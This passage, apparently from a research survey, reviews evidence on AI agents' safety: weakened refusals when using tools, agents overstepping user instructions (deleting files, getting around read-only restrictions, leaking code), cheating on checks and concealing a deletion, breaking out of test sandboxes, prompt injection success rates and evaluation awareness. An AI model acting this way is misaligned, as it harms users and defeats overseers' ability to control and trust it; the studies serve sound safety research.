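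Rodríguez and colleagues found that models using tools still had much of the information they needed to refuse harmful requests. In the eight models tested, a direction calculated from chat separated harmful from harmless agent requests with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.91. But at the same harm score, a model was less likely to refuse with tools than in chat. On this account, tools mainly weaken the link between recognising harm and refusing.

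Gupta and colleagues tested how much of the problem a weakened refusal signal could explain. For each harmful request in the agent setting, they reset the signal to its value for the matching chat prompt. The reset prevented 13% of the unsafe calls in Llama 3.1 70B, 20% in Mistral, 24% in Qwen, 34% in Command R and 90% in Gemma. Because most unsafe calls remained in every model except Gemma, the weakened signal is unlikely to be the whole cause in the other four. In most of the prevented cases, the model stopped using a tool rather than making a safe call. Of the calls that the models still made, 80% to 96% were unsafe.

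Other results from the same experiment are even harder to explain by a single refusal direction. In Llama 3.1 70B, the signal was no weaker with tools than in chat, yet 23% of the requests it had refused in chat led to unsafe calls. Removing the direction made Qwen and Gemma refuse a larger share of harmful chat requests, the opposite of what we would expect from Arditi and colleagues' finding. Refusal may depend on several directions, or on different layers and parts of the text, which resetting one number would miss.

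### A repair without retraining

If structured tool descriptions make refusal less likely, a model could judge the request before seeing them. Pan and colleagues built a safeguard called SafeKeep that works this way. The model first receives the request with its tools described in plain text, and answers only whether carrying it out would be unsafe. If the answer is no, the harness passes the request to the ordinary agent; otherwise, it blocks the tools and starts a refusal for the model to finish.

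SafeKeep raised the average refusal rate of four models from 23.8% to 70.6% on 176 harmful requests from AgentHarm. The rate rose from 5% to 72% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 11% to 73% for Qwen3 8B, from 40% to 80% for Gemini 3.1 Flash and from 39% to 57% for GPT-5.4-mini.

Adding a separate safety check accounts for part of this improvement. When Pan and colleagues ran the same check with structured descriptions, average refusal reached 45%, so plain text added about 26 points. Nearly all of that gain came from the two small open models. Plain text added 9 points for Gemini, while GPT-5.4-mini refused more often with structured descriptions (66%) than with plain text (57%). The format may therefore be a much smaller problem for commercial models than for the small open ones.

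SafeKeep also seems to have made the agents less useful. Overall accuracy rose from 60.9% to 79.6% on a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests. Together with the refusal rates, these figures imply that accuracy on harmless requests fell from about 98% to 89%. Pan and colleagues didn't test the four models as chatbots on these requests, so we can't tell how much of the gap between chatbot and agent SafeKeep closed.

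### Newer models and different harnesses

The newest models with matched results are from OpenAI's GPT series. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (Lee, Sriram and Erichson, October 2026) tested four of them, both alone and inside five harnesses built for scientific research. The researchers used 50 requests for ways to make chemicals more harmful and asked each one three times. The table gives the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer when the researchers asked directly.

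| Harness | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-6-Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the model alone) | 2% | 4% | 10% | 4% |
| CACTUS | 4% | 8% | 14% | 2% |
| ChemToolAgent | 20% | 8% | 10% | 4% |
| Biomni | 24% | 14% | 8% | 4% |
| STELLA | 2% | 4% | 8% | 2% |
| DrugAgent | 72% | 50% | 28% | 4% |

Each request accounts for two percentage points, so the smallest differences mean little. The large ones depend on the harness. DrugAgent made GPT-5.2 far more likely to help, while STELLA made no difference. Poor scientific ability doesn't explain STELLA's safer result, because STELLA was also the more capable agent here. It raised GPT-5.2's score on a set of difficult science questions from 62% to 76%, while DrugAgent lowered it to 28%.

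GPT-6-Luna's rate of harmful answers barely changed in any harness, but two other results suggest that OpenAI had not fixed the problem. First, GPT-6-Luna explicitly refused 46% of the time on its own but only 9% of the time inside DrugAgent. Most of its answers there were neither refusals nor harmful enough to count, and incomplete or mistaken answers offer little protection once a model becomes better at chemistry. Second, when the researchers tried to get past its safeguards, they succeeded on 2% of requests with GPT-6-Luna alone and on 8% to 30% inside the harnesses. For GPT-5.5, the success rate rose from 2% to between 38% and 60%. For GPT-5.2, it was already 56% without a harness, and one harness lowered it to 36%.

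Tools don't seem to explain these increases. When Biomni ran on GPT-5.5, it gave harmful answers to 60% of the deliberate attacks with its tools switched off and 56% with them on. The cause might be the harness's instructions or its repeated calls to the model, but Lee and colleagues couldn't isolate it, because switching off one component changes how the others work. They also relied on GPT-5.5 to judge every answer and had no chemist check whether the advice would work. Every harmful result was a written answer, so the experiment shows that a harness can weaken a model's refusals, but not that the agent would do anything dangerous in a laboratory.

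None of these experiments included the most capable models of late 2026. Several used models that are small by current standards, with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The differences between the four GPT models are reason enough not to apply the small models' figures to the newest ones.

### Agency or present training

In the experiments, many agents refused less often than chatbots built on the same model. Whether that counts against agents in general depends on the cause. If acting through tools inevitably makes models less likely to refuse, a company can avoid the problem only by giving its systems less autonomy. If the cause is how developers currently train models and write harnesses, the company could fix the problem and keep the agent.

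Most of the evidence favours the second explanation, because it shows that acting does not unavoidably make a model refuse less. Rodríguez and colleagues found that models refused less after only seeing a list of tools, even though they were still told to answer in prose. Pan and colleagues more than doubled the average refusal rate without reducing what the agents could do once a request passed the check. STELLA left GPT-5.2's response to plain harmful requests unchanged, and safety reminders nearly closed the gap for Gemma.

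The case isn't settled, because no group has fully removed the gap across a range of models. Rodríguez and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the gap comes from a model's initial training, later safety training, training in tool use or some combination. Nobody has yet reported training the same model with and without examples of harmful tool calls in its safety training, then testing both versions as chatbots and agents. That experiment would distinguish between these explanations much better than more measurements of finished models.

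Even with better training, agents may struggle to recognize a harmful project when each step is harmless on its own, such as looking up a person's employer, finding their daily route and booking a car. A chatbot that receives the whole plan can refuse it, but an agent may only receive the next step. Chiang and colleagues' result on choosing one action at a time is some evidence for this, though it rests on a difference of three refusals. Cartagena and Teixeira scored each tool call separately, so their test couldn't detect harm that builds up over several permitted calls.

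Even a gap that is easy to fix affects people who use agents until someone fixes it. Lee and colleagues recommend testing the complete agent again whenever a company changes the model, the instructions, the tools or how they work together. A developer that tests only its chatbot could unknowingly release an agent that refuses far less often.

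## Tests of whether agents stay within their instructions

Most people who use agents mean no harm, so refusal rates are little help in predicting what will happen to them. They care whether the agent does what they asked and nothing more. In 2026, several research groups gave agents ordinary tasks and counted how often the agents did something the user had not authorised.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, give an example that resembles the inbox with 4,000 emails. Emily asks an agent to suggest which work emails she could archive or delete. The agent returns a list of suggestions, but it has already archived several threads and deleted a handful of emails. Only promotions are gone, so Emily has lost nothing she needed, but the agent made the decisions itself when she had asked for an assistant's help.

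### AuthorizationBench

In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues published AuthorizationBench, a set of tests for counting cases in which agents overstep their instructions, whether or not any damage follows. They began with 44 documented cases from online forums, news reports, policy documents and research papers. For each case they recorded the user's instruction, what would count as finishing the task, and which actions went beyond the instruction. In one example, a user asks an agent to work out why a program will not compile and to consult an online forum. The agent finds the right fix but also posts sensitive code to the forum from the user's account.

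They rebuilt each case as a task with simulated email, shops, files and other services, then made 242 more tasks, each by changing one feature of an existing task. That feature could be the field (such as healthcare or travel), how much damage overstepping would do, or what tempted the agent to overstep. The temptation might be a vague instruction, an urgent-looking item next to the right one, or a shortcut that saved several steps. Language models wrote most of the material. Two people checked 35 of the 286 tasks and found nearly all of those well designed.

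Every task could be finished safely, but no technical barrier stopped the agent from overstepping. The agent could also write to a simulated user, who agreed to anything within the instruction, refused anything beyond it and never volunteered a warning.

Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, each at low and high reasoning effort (how much a model works through a problem before it acts) and in three harnesses. Each of these 24 combinations ran on 286 tasks, for a total of 6,864 runs. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, checked each run against the list of forbidden actions. A person judged 100 of the runs and agreed with Opus on 97.

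Agents overstepped in 19.2% of the runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in OpenAI's harness. In 92% of the runs with an overstep, the agent also finished the task, so a user who checked only the result could easily have missed the overstep.

More reasoning made almost no difference overall, with agents overstepping their instructions in 19.3% of runs at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. But with more reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 17.0% to 13.9%, while Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 16.2% to 19.6%.

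Higher stakes didn't clearly make agents more careful either. Zhang and colleagues compared 91 pairs of tasks that differed in whether overstepping would directly harm someone's safety or privacy. They counted lost money and lost data as harm of this kind. Agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs when it would cause such harm and 20.8% when it wouldn't, a difference that could be due to chance.

Zhang and colleagues' results don't support their claim that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authority in one of them. They built every task from a case in which an agent had already overstepped, and they put a temptation into each one. Ordinary work presumably contains fewer temptations, so the everyday rate could be much lower. But the test could also understate the rate, because it counted only the forbidden actions on each task's list and limited each run to five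 minutes, which leaves out mistakes that appear only in long jobs.

A smaller experiment suggests that oversteps tend to cluster in particular combinations of agent and task. Zhang and colleagues ran 30 of the tasks three times with each of the 24 combinations of model, effort and harness. If every run had the same one-in-five chance of an overstep, nearly half of the sets of three runs would have included at least one, but only 24.3% did. Developers could find many of these oversteps by testing, but a user whose task triggers one may well see it again if they repeat the task.

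### Asking the user first

Agents that consulted the user before finishing the task overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for agents that did not. They overstepped less often with all four models and all three harnesses. This difference does not establish that making agents ask would cut overstepping by a third.

The figures are only correlational, because the agents chose when to ask. An agent may be more likely to ask when the limits of its task are easy to notice, and it might then have stayed within them without asking. After Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and field of work, the odds of overstepping were still 40% lower when the agent asked. They did not adjust for how obvious the limits were in each task.

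In 313 runs, the agent both overstepped and contacted the user. In 214 of them (68.4%), it made contact only after the first overstep, when the user could no longer prevent it. The 14.0% figure therefore combines timely and late questions, so the benefit of a timely question could be larger or smaller than the gap suggests.

An experiment could settle this by randomly choosing which runs must stop for the user's permission before a consequential step. It would still need real users, because the simulated user always answered at once and always knew what to refuse, which can't be expected of a busy person approving an agent's twentieth request that day.

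### Coding agents that do too much

Research on overstepping was scarce before AuthorizationBench. In *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, Rashidi (2026) reviewed 39 papers on keeping coding agents secure and classified only one as measuring unrequested actions on harmless tasks. None of the access-control papers addressed the problem. Rashidi cites rates of up to 17.1% for such actions, but the original research includes higher rates.

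*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents stay within their instructions, using 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish and two belong to the project. The fifth looks old but holds the only copy of the passwords for a live system. A careful agent would delete the rubbish and ask about the rest, but three of the four products tested deleted the passwords.

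Qu and colleagues ran the same three models in four products. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI mostly let the agent proceed, while OpenHands asks before continuing. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent overstepped its instructions.

| Product | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M2.7 | GLM 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
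| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

Across all the models tested, the permissive products had rates of 5.4% to 27.7%, while OpenHands had rates of 0.2% to 4.5%. OpenHands also finished slightly more of its tasks, 75% compared with 70% to 74%, though Qu and colleagues left out its runs that exceeded the time limit. On these figures, a product that stops to ask is much safer and has little disadvantage for the user.

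The same group's next test did not reproduce this result. *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran four products with five models on 10,000 harmless tasks. OpenHands overstepped most often, in 36.2% of runs on average, compared with 11.2% to 16.1% for the other three. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, its rate rose from 1.1% in the earlier test to 42.8%.

SNARE's rates are higher partly by design. The software learns which scenarios make a given agent overstep and runs more of those, and it adds text or files that nudge the agent towards doing too much. Qu and colleagues therefore say the results show how often they could elicit overstepping, not how often it happens in normal use. They also counted as overstepping any file the agent added or removed unasked, even if the user would have accepted the change.

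These changes applied to all four products, so they alone don't explain why OpenHands fell from first place to last. It might, for instance, leave more working files behind, which would count against it only in the second test. In AuthorizationBench, OpenHands was at 18.1%, about level with the other harnesses at 19.6% and 19.7%. These three results don't show whether a product that asks questions is safer. To find out, researchers would have to test the same product with its questions switched on and then off.

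Users may be able to reduce overstepping by stating what the agent is allowed to do. Qu and colleagues tested this in Claude Code with 76 pairs of requests that differed only in whether they stated the permitted scope. Depending on the model, agents overstepped in 0% to 3.9% of runs with the statement and 15.8% to 21.1% without it. The size of the benefit is uncertain, because the difference for GLM 4.6 shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6 in the larger and more varied set of scenarios. Tests that spell out the limits in every request could also make an agent look safer than it would be with users who don't.

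*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) came closest to testing an agent on an assistant's job. Lim and Neo took 100 real coding sessions, cut each one off partway and had a model play the user from there. In one scenario, this user only asked questions, such as why some code was slow, and never requested a change. GPT-5.6 Terra still edited files in 6 of the 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and Kimi K3 in 31. Some edits changed only comments or documentation. In one run, the user asked how feasible a change would be, and DeepSeek replied that it had already made the change.

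Lim and Neo also tested what agents do when they need to edit a file that is marked read-only. Each of the three models got around the restriction in 87 to 94 of 100 sessions. Because an agent could reasonably mistake the restriction for a fault, Lim and Neo repeated the test with a written rule against editing read-only files. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek never broke the rule, but Kimi K3 did in 13 sessions.

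### Instructions planted by strangers

Agents can also overstep their instructions because a stranger's prompt injection misleads them. Indirect prompt injection matters most to people with harmless intentions. Salbego (2026), in *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents*, defines it as an attack through content the agent retrieves, such as a document, web page or support ticket. The user may never see the injected text.

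By late 2026, the best models resisted most standard attacks. OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol withstood 97.13% of indirect injections and 99.99% of direct ones (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*), so about one indirect attack in 35 succeeded. That failure rate may be tolerable if hostile emails are rare, but not for an agent that reads thousands of messages from strangers and can make payments.

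An attacker can also try more than once. The security company Gray Swan runs public contests in which people attack models with prompt injections and other tricks. In the November 2026 contest, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. If each attempt were independent, an attacker would have about a 26% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries against GPT-6.1 Terra, and about a 70% chance in ten tries against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

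Success rates also depend on who is attacking. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes two tests of a Claude Code setting that replaces requests for the user's approval with an automatic safety check. An outside firm hired by Anthropic ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each and never succeeded. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack for this setting and succeeded in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of attempts. Both results can be correct, because the firm could be confident after 720 failures that its own scenarios rarely work, but it had no data on other attacks.

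Attacks may not be the main reason that agents overstep their instructions. Zhang and colleagues compared 87 pairs of tasks in which the pressure to overstep came either from a planted instruction or from something innocent, such as an ambiguous request. Agents overstepped in 17.6% of runs with the planted instruction and 23.5% with the innocent pressure. A skilled attacker who adapted to each model would probably do better than the fixed instructions used here. Still, even a perfect defense against attackers would not prevent most of the overstepping in these tasks.

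### Large differences and rapid change

One model's results can be a poor guide to another's. Gray Swan's tracker, launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat, meaning that they satisfy the check on a task without doing the job properly. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the test has 25 scenarios and that Gray Swan repeated each version five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

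The table combines results from the tracker, Faisal's article, and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
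| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Google's three models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so a buyer can't infer much from the company's name. Results on one test also don't predict results on another. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more than any other model in Gray Swan's test, but in AuthorizationBench it overstepped in 19.6% of runs, almost exactly the average. Cheating to pass a check and exceeding a user's instructions can overlap, as the deleted file shows, but a model can be much worse at avoiding one than the other.

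Behaviour can also change greatly between models released months apart. Anthropic tested its models in a sandbox, a closed-off computer environment, that it had deliberately left with gaps a model could exploit. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios. Its successor, Claude Mythos 5.2, did so in 3.1%, and Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3%, Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026).

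Newer models don't always behave better. According to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulated cybersecurity exercises more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. The Institute had switched off the safeguards that normally block such activity, so it measured what the model attempted, not what the released product would have allowed.

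### How far the tests can be trusted

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently than it would in real use. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and it makes good results harder to interpret than bad ones. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) in 96% of cases. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.2 voiced such suspicions more often than the company's other recent models, and acknowledged that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

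Some of the fall from 39% to 3.1% could therefore reflect better recognition of tests. This is unlikely to explain the whole fall, because Opus 5.5 had almost the same low rate as Mythos 5.2 but wrote less often that it might be in a test. But a model may detect signs of a test without mentioning them, so the comparison doesn't rule out that explanation.

More realistic tests can make it harder for models to notice that they are being tested. Lim and Neo continued real coding sessions, which left fewer signs of a test. In 900 runs, no model stated that it was in a test and five wondered about it, a rate no higher than in real sessions. Another model could not reliably tell these runs from real ones when it compared them. The agents still got around read-only restrictions on files and edited code without being asked, which suggests that overstepping isn't just a product of artificial scenarios.

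Scoring is another source of error. Researchers usually rely on people or language models to spot cheating, and both can be unreliable, according to Efroni (2026) in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*. Efroni built shortcuts into the tasks so that software could automatically detect when an agent used one. The AI Security Institute uses a language model to look for cheating in its own tests, and treats the rates it finds as lower bounds because the model may miss some cases. Asking the agents does not solve the problem. All five models in the Institute's cybersecurity tests cheated, and when questioned afterwards they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

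Most of these tests also examine one agent at a time, although companies increasingly run agents in teams. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see one another's work. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. When the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% copied it. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A low rate of cheating among agents tested alone may therefore be weak evidence that they will rarely cheat in a team.

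In October 2026, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing evidence that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR concluded that the company's monitoring was weaker than it had appeared.

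METR was assessing catastrophic risk, which is much harder to rule out than an agent deleting an email. Its objection applies less to everyday overstepping, which researchers can provoke in minutes and which also happens in real use. But it still limits what anyone can infer from a low score. Although a test can prove that an agent is capable of overstepping, good behavior may only mean that the testers didn't find the right situation.

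### No assistant to compare with

Almost none of these tests included an assistant. Running them unchanged on one would not help, because an assistant without tools cannot delete a file or post to a forum, so it would score zero even if it gave terrible advice. For example, an assistant might list the password file in the five-file folder as rubbish, and a hurried user might delete it.

To compare agents with assistants, researchers would have to count the damage done with each, such as lost files, leaked data and unwanted payments, rather than instances of overstepping. When a user deletes an important email on an assistant's advice, nobody has exceeded their authority, but the email is still lost. AuthorizationBench offers a starting point, since 185 of its 286 tasks involve direct harm of this kind. Agents overstepped in about 19% of the runs on those tasks. The comparison still needs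 a figure for how often people would do the same damage with an assistant's help.

That figure depends on how often the assistant recommends the harmful action and how often people accept the recommendation. For prompt injection, researchers would need to measure how often a planted instruction misleads an assistant and how often its user then acts on the result.

Lim and Neo's test with questions only is the exception, because an assistant without tools would clearly have given the user the information they wanted and changed nothing. The agents made unrequested edits in 6% to 31% of sessions, and every one resulted from giving the model tools it didn't need for the job. A company could prevent those edits and still use agents by withholding permission to change files until the user asks for a change.

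## Reliability on long tasks

An agent can stay within every limit its user sets and still get the job wrong. A long job gives it many chances to make mistakes, and an early one can spoil all the work that follows. With an assistant, a person who checks each step may catch a mistake before the system builds on it.

### How small errors add up

If an agent independently makes a mistake with probability *e* at each step, and any mistake ruins the task, then a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. For example, if *e* is 1%, a 50-step task succeeds about 61% of the time.

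Now suppose a person reviews every step and catches a share *d* of the mistakes. The remaining error rate is *e*(1 − *d*). For the same 1% error rate, the chances of success are:

| Steps in the task | Nobody checks | Reviewer catches 30% of mistakes | Reviewer catches 80% of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 93% | 98% |
| 50 | 61% | 70% | 90% |
| 200 | 13% | 25% | 67% |

The benefit depends heavily on *d*. For the 50-step task to succeed 99% of the time, the reviewer would have to catch 98% of the mistakes.

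The same formula applies to an agent that checks its own work. If it finds and fixes 80% of its mistakes, it succeeds as often as an agent that doesn't check its work but has a reviewer who catches 80% of its mistakes. A human reviewer therefore helps only by catching mistakes the agent would have missed.

Success rates are also only a rough guide to harm, because an agent that gives up halfway through an inbox and one that deletes an airline booking each count as one failure.

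### Time horizons

Counting steps is an awkward way to measure a task's length. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that repeated failures and retries can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80. METR instead measures a task by how long a skilled person needs to do it. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, such as 50%.

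METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how time horizons are measured. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. Agents usually finish these tasks several times faster than people do, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works alone for two hours.

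The horizon depends strongly on the required success rate. METR found that GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes but an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum post on the results.

The estimates are also imprecise, especially for long tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes an enlarged set of 228 tasks, 31 of which would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. On the new set, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 320 minutes, with a plausible range of 170 to 729 minutes. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, though the model had not changed.

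The rate of improvement is better established than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. If those times were consistently wrong by as much as people differ from one another, every horizon would move by a factor of 2.3. But the horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

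### From even odds to near certainty

Few people would hand important work to an agent that fails half the time. They would want to know which tasks it completes almost every time. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, proposed a simple way to work this out. Ord suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task, much as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. The probability of success is then

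*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*),

where *t* is the human time for the task and *h* is the 50% horizon. A task as long as the horizon succeeds half the time, and one twice as long succeeds a quarter of the time. Rearranged, the formula gives the longest task an agent can complete with probability *p*, which is *h* × log₂(1/*p*). For an agent with an eight-hour horizon:

| Required success rate | Longest task, in human time |
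|---|---|
| 50% | 8 hours |
| 80% | 2 hours 35 minutes |
| 90% | 1 hour 13 minutes |
| 99% | 7 minutes |
| 99.9% | 42 seconds |

By this estimate, an agent that succeeds half the time on tasks requiring a full day's work succeeds 99% of the time only on tasks of seven minutes or less. Someone who read only the 50% figure would badly overestimate what they could safely leave it to do.

Nobody has checked the 99% figures directly. METR doesn't report them because they would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. The existing data suggest that Ord's formula, if anything, overestimates horizons at high reliability. It gives GPT-5 an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, but METR found 25. At 99%, the formula gives about two minutes, while a curve of the type METR uses, drawn through both of its GPT-5 figures, gives about half a minute. Both estimates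 are far below the headline horizon.

### What the simple formulas leave out

In practice, agents consistently succeed at some tasks and consistently fail at others, whereas the compounding formula and Ord's formula both assume that failure is random and equally likely at every point in a task. METR looked at tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had been a coin toss, only about 3% of the tasks would have given the same result six times in a row.

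Because of this clustering, the simple formula can make agents look far less reliable on long tasks than they are. Suppose an agent makes no mistakes on half of its tasks and errs at 2% of steps on the other half. Its average error rate is 1%, but it completes 51% of 200-step tasks, compared with 13% if the errors were spread evenly. The formula can also exaggerate how much a reviewer helps, since half of the tasks in this example contain no errors to catch.

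Difficulty for AI models also doesn't rise evenly with the time a task takes a person. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's 228 tasks using results from 26 AI models. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that take two minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily. An agent whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to five hours, though both increases are tenfold.

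Other evidence suggests that error rates rise during a task. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha et al., 2025) tested models on a task that needed no planning, in which they looked up the numbers that matched certain words and added them to a running total. The models became less accurate over successive turns. To find out why, the researchers varied the share of wrong answers in the record of a model's earlier turns. Models made more new mistakes when that share was higher. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned at length before answering mostly avoided it.

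Agents can also recover from mistakes, but their record at this is poor. Bengio and colleagues noted in February 2026 that leading systems still had trouble recovering from basic errors in longer tasks. Wang and colleagues examined how this happens in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, mostly on research questions. They used Claude to read each run in full and trace the failure to its source.

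The original mistake typically occurred 18% of the way through the run, and its effect became visible after a further 67% of the run. In a 50-step task, that would mean a mistake at step 9 with no visible effect for about another 33 steps. In 72% of the failed runs, something in the record contradicted the mistake before the failure, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but the response never removed the error.

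Wang and colleagues describe a run in a simulated software company where the agent had to ask a coworker named Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and then waited 81 turns for a reply. Of its 98 actions, only the renaming and the misdirected message changed anything outside the agent, so a reviewer would have needed to check only those two.

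These results can't show how often agents recover, because the sample includes only failed runs, and a run in which the agent fixed its mistake would usually have succeeded. The runs also come from older collections, and relying on Claude to diagnose them adds some uncertainty. The results do suggest that someone who approves only the final result would be checking long after the error. According to Wang and colleagues, the most useful check would be an independent judge that reads the evidence the agents ignored. That judge could be a person or another AI system.

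Restoring the agent to an earlier point would have solved the problem less often. It would have worked in 35 of the 95 runs, but in 56 the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again. Restoring an agent also does not undo emails it has already sent, and some agents repeat payments after a restart.

Some failures came from the software around the agent rather than from the agent's steps. In 26 of 58 runs of one system, the model provider's content filter stopped the agent that coordinated the others. The harness then produced a final answer that no agent had written.

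### Consistency over repeated runs

An agent that succeeds half the time on every task has the same average success rate as one that always succeeds on half its tasks and always fails on the rest. To tell them apart, researchers run each task several times. *τ-bench* (Yao et al., 2024), which tests how agents deal with simulated customers, introduced a measure called pass^*k*, the probability that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of *k* separate attempts. On this test, GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the tasks on average, and it succeeded in all eight of eight attempts on fewer than a quarter of the retail tasks.

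Two agents that each succeed half the time can differ in how consistently they complete a given task. One might have a 50% chance on every task. The other, resembling GPT-5 in METR's tests, might always complete a third of tasks, never complete another third and have a 50% chance on the rest. The first agent would succeed eight times in a row on 0.4% of tasks and the second on 33%. The first would succeed at least once in eight tries on nearly every task, and the second on only two-thirds.

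The second agent is easier to use safely. A company can test it, give it the jobs it always gets right and assign the others to people. The first agent's failures would be unpredictable, so someone would have to check all of its work. But an agent that consistently mishandles one type of request will do so for every customer who makes it.

Recent agents were still inconsistent on long tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, discussed METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6, including 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. The model solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably. These results suggest that the model is capable of more long tasks than it can be relied on to complete without supervision.

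### How much review a reliability target requires

Companies can let an agent finish the cases it seems sure about and send the others to a person. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, READY, for working out how much review this takes. The user sets a target for the combined accuracy of the agent and its reviewers. READY then finds which rule for sending cases to a person meets that target with the least review, and tests that rule on new cases.

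The test used 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent searched the record, gave an answer and stated how confident it was. Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 72.5%. To reach a target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. A ranking by accuracy alone would put GPT-5.4 slightly ahead, but using it would require 96 more reviews for every 1,000 patients.

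The amount of review seems large for a gain of about three percentage points. A clinician could raise GPT-5.4's average to 76% by reviewing a random 12% of its cases and correcting every error in them. Part of the difference probably comes from READY's stricter standard, which requires statistical evidence from new cases that the target is met. Even with this review, one verdict in four could be wrong, which many hospitals would not accept.

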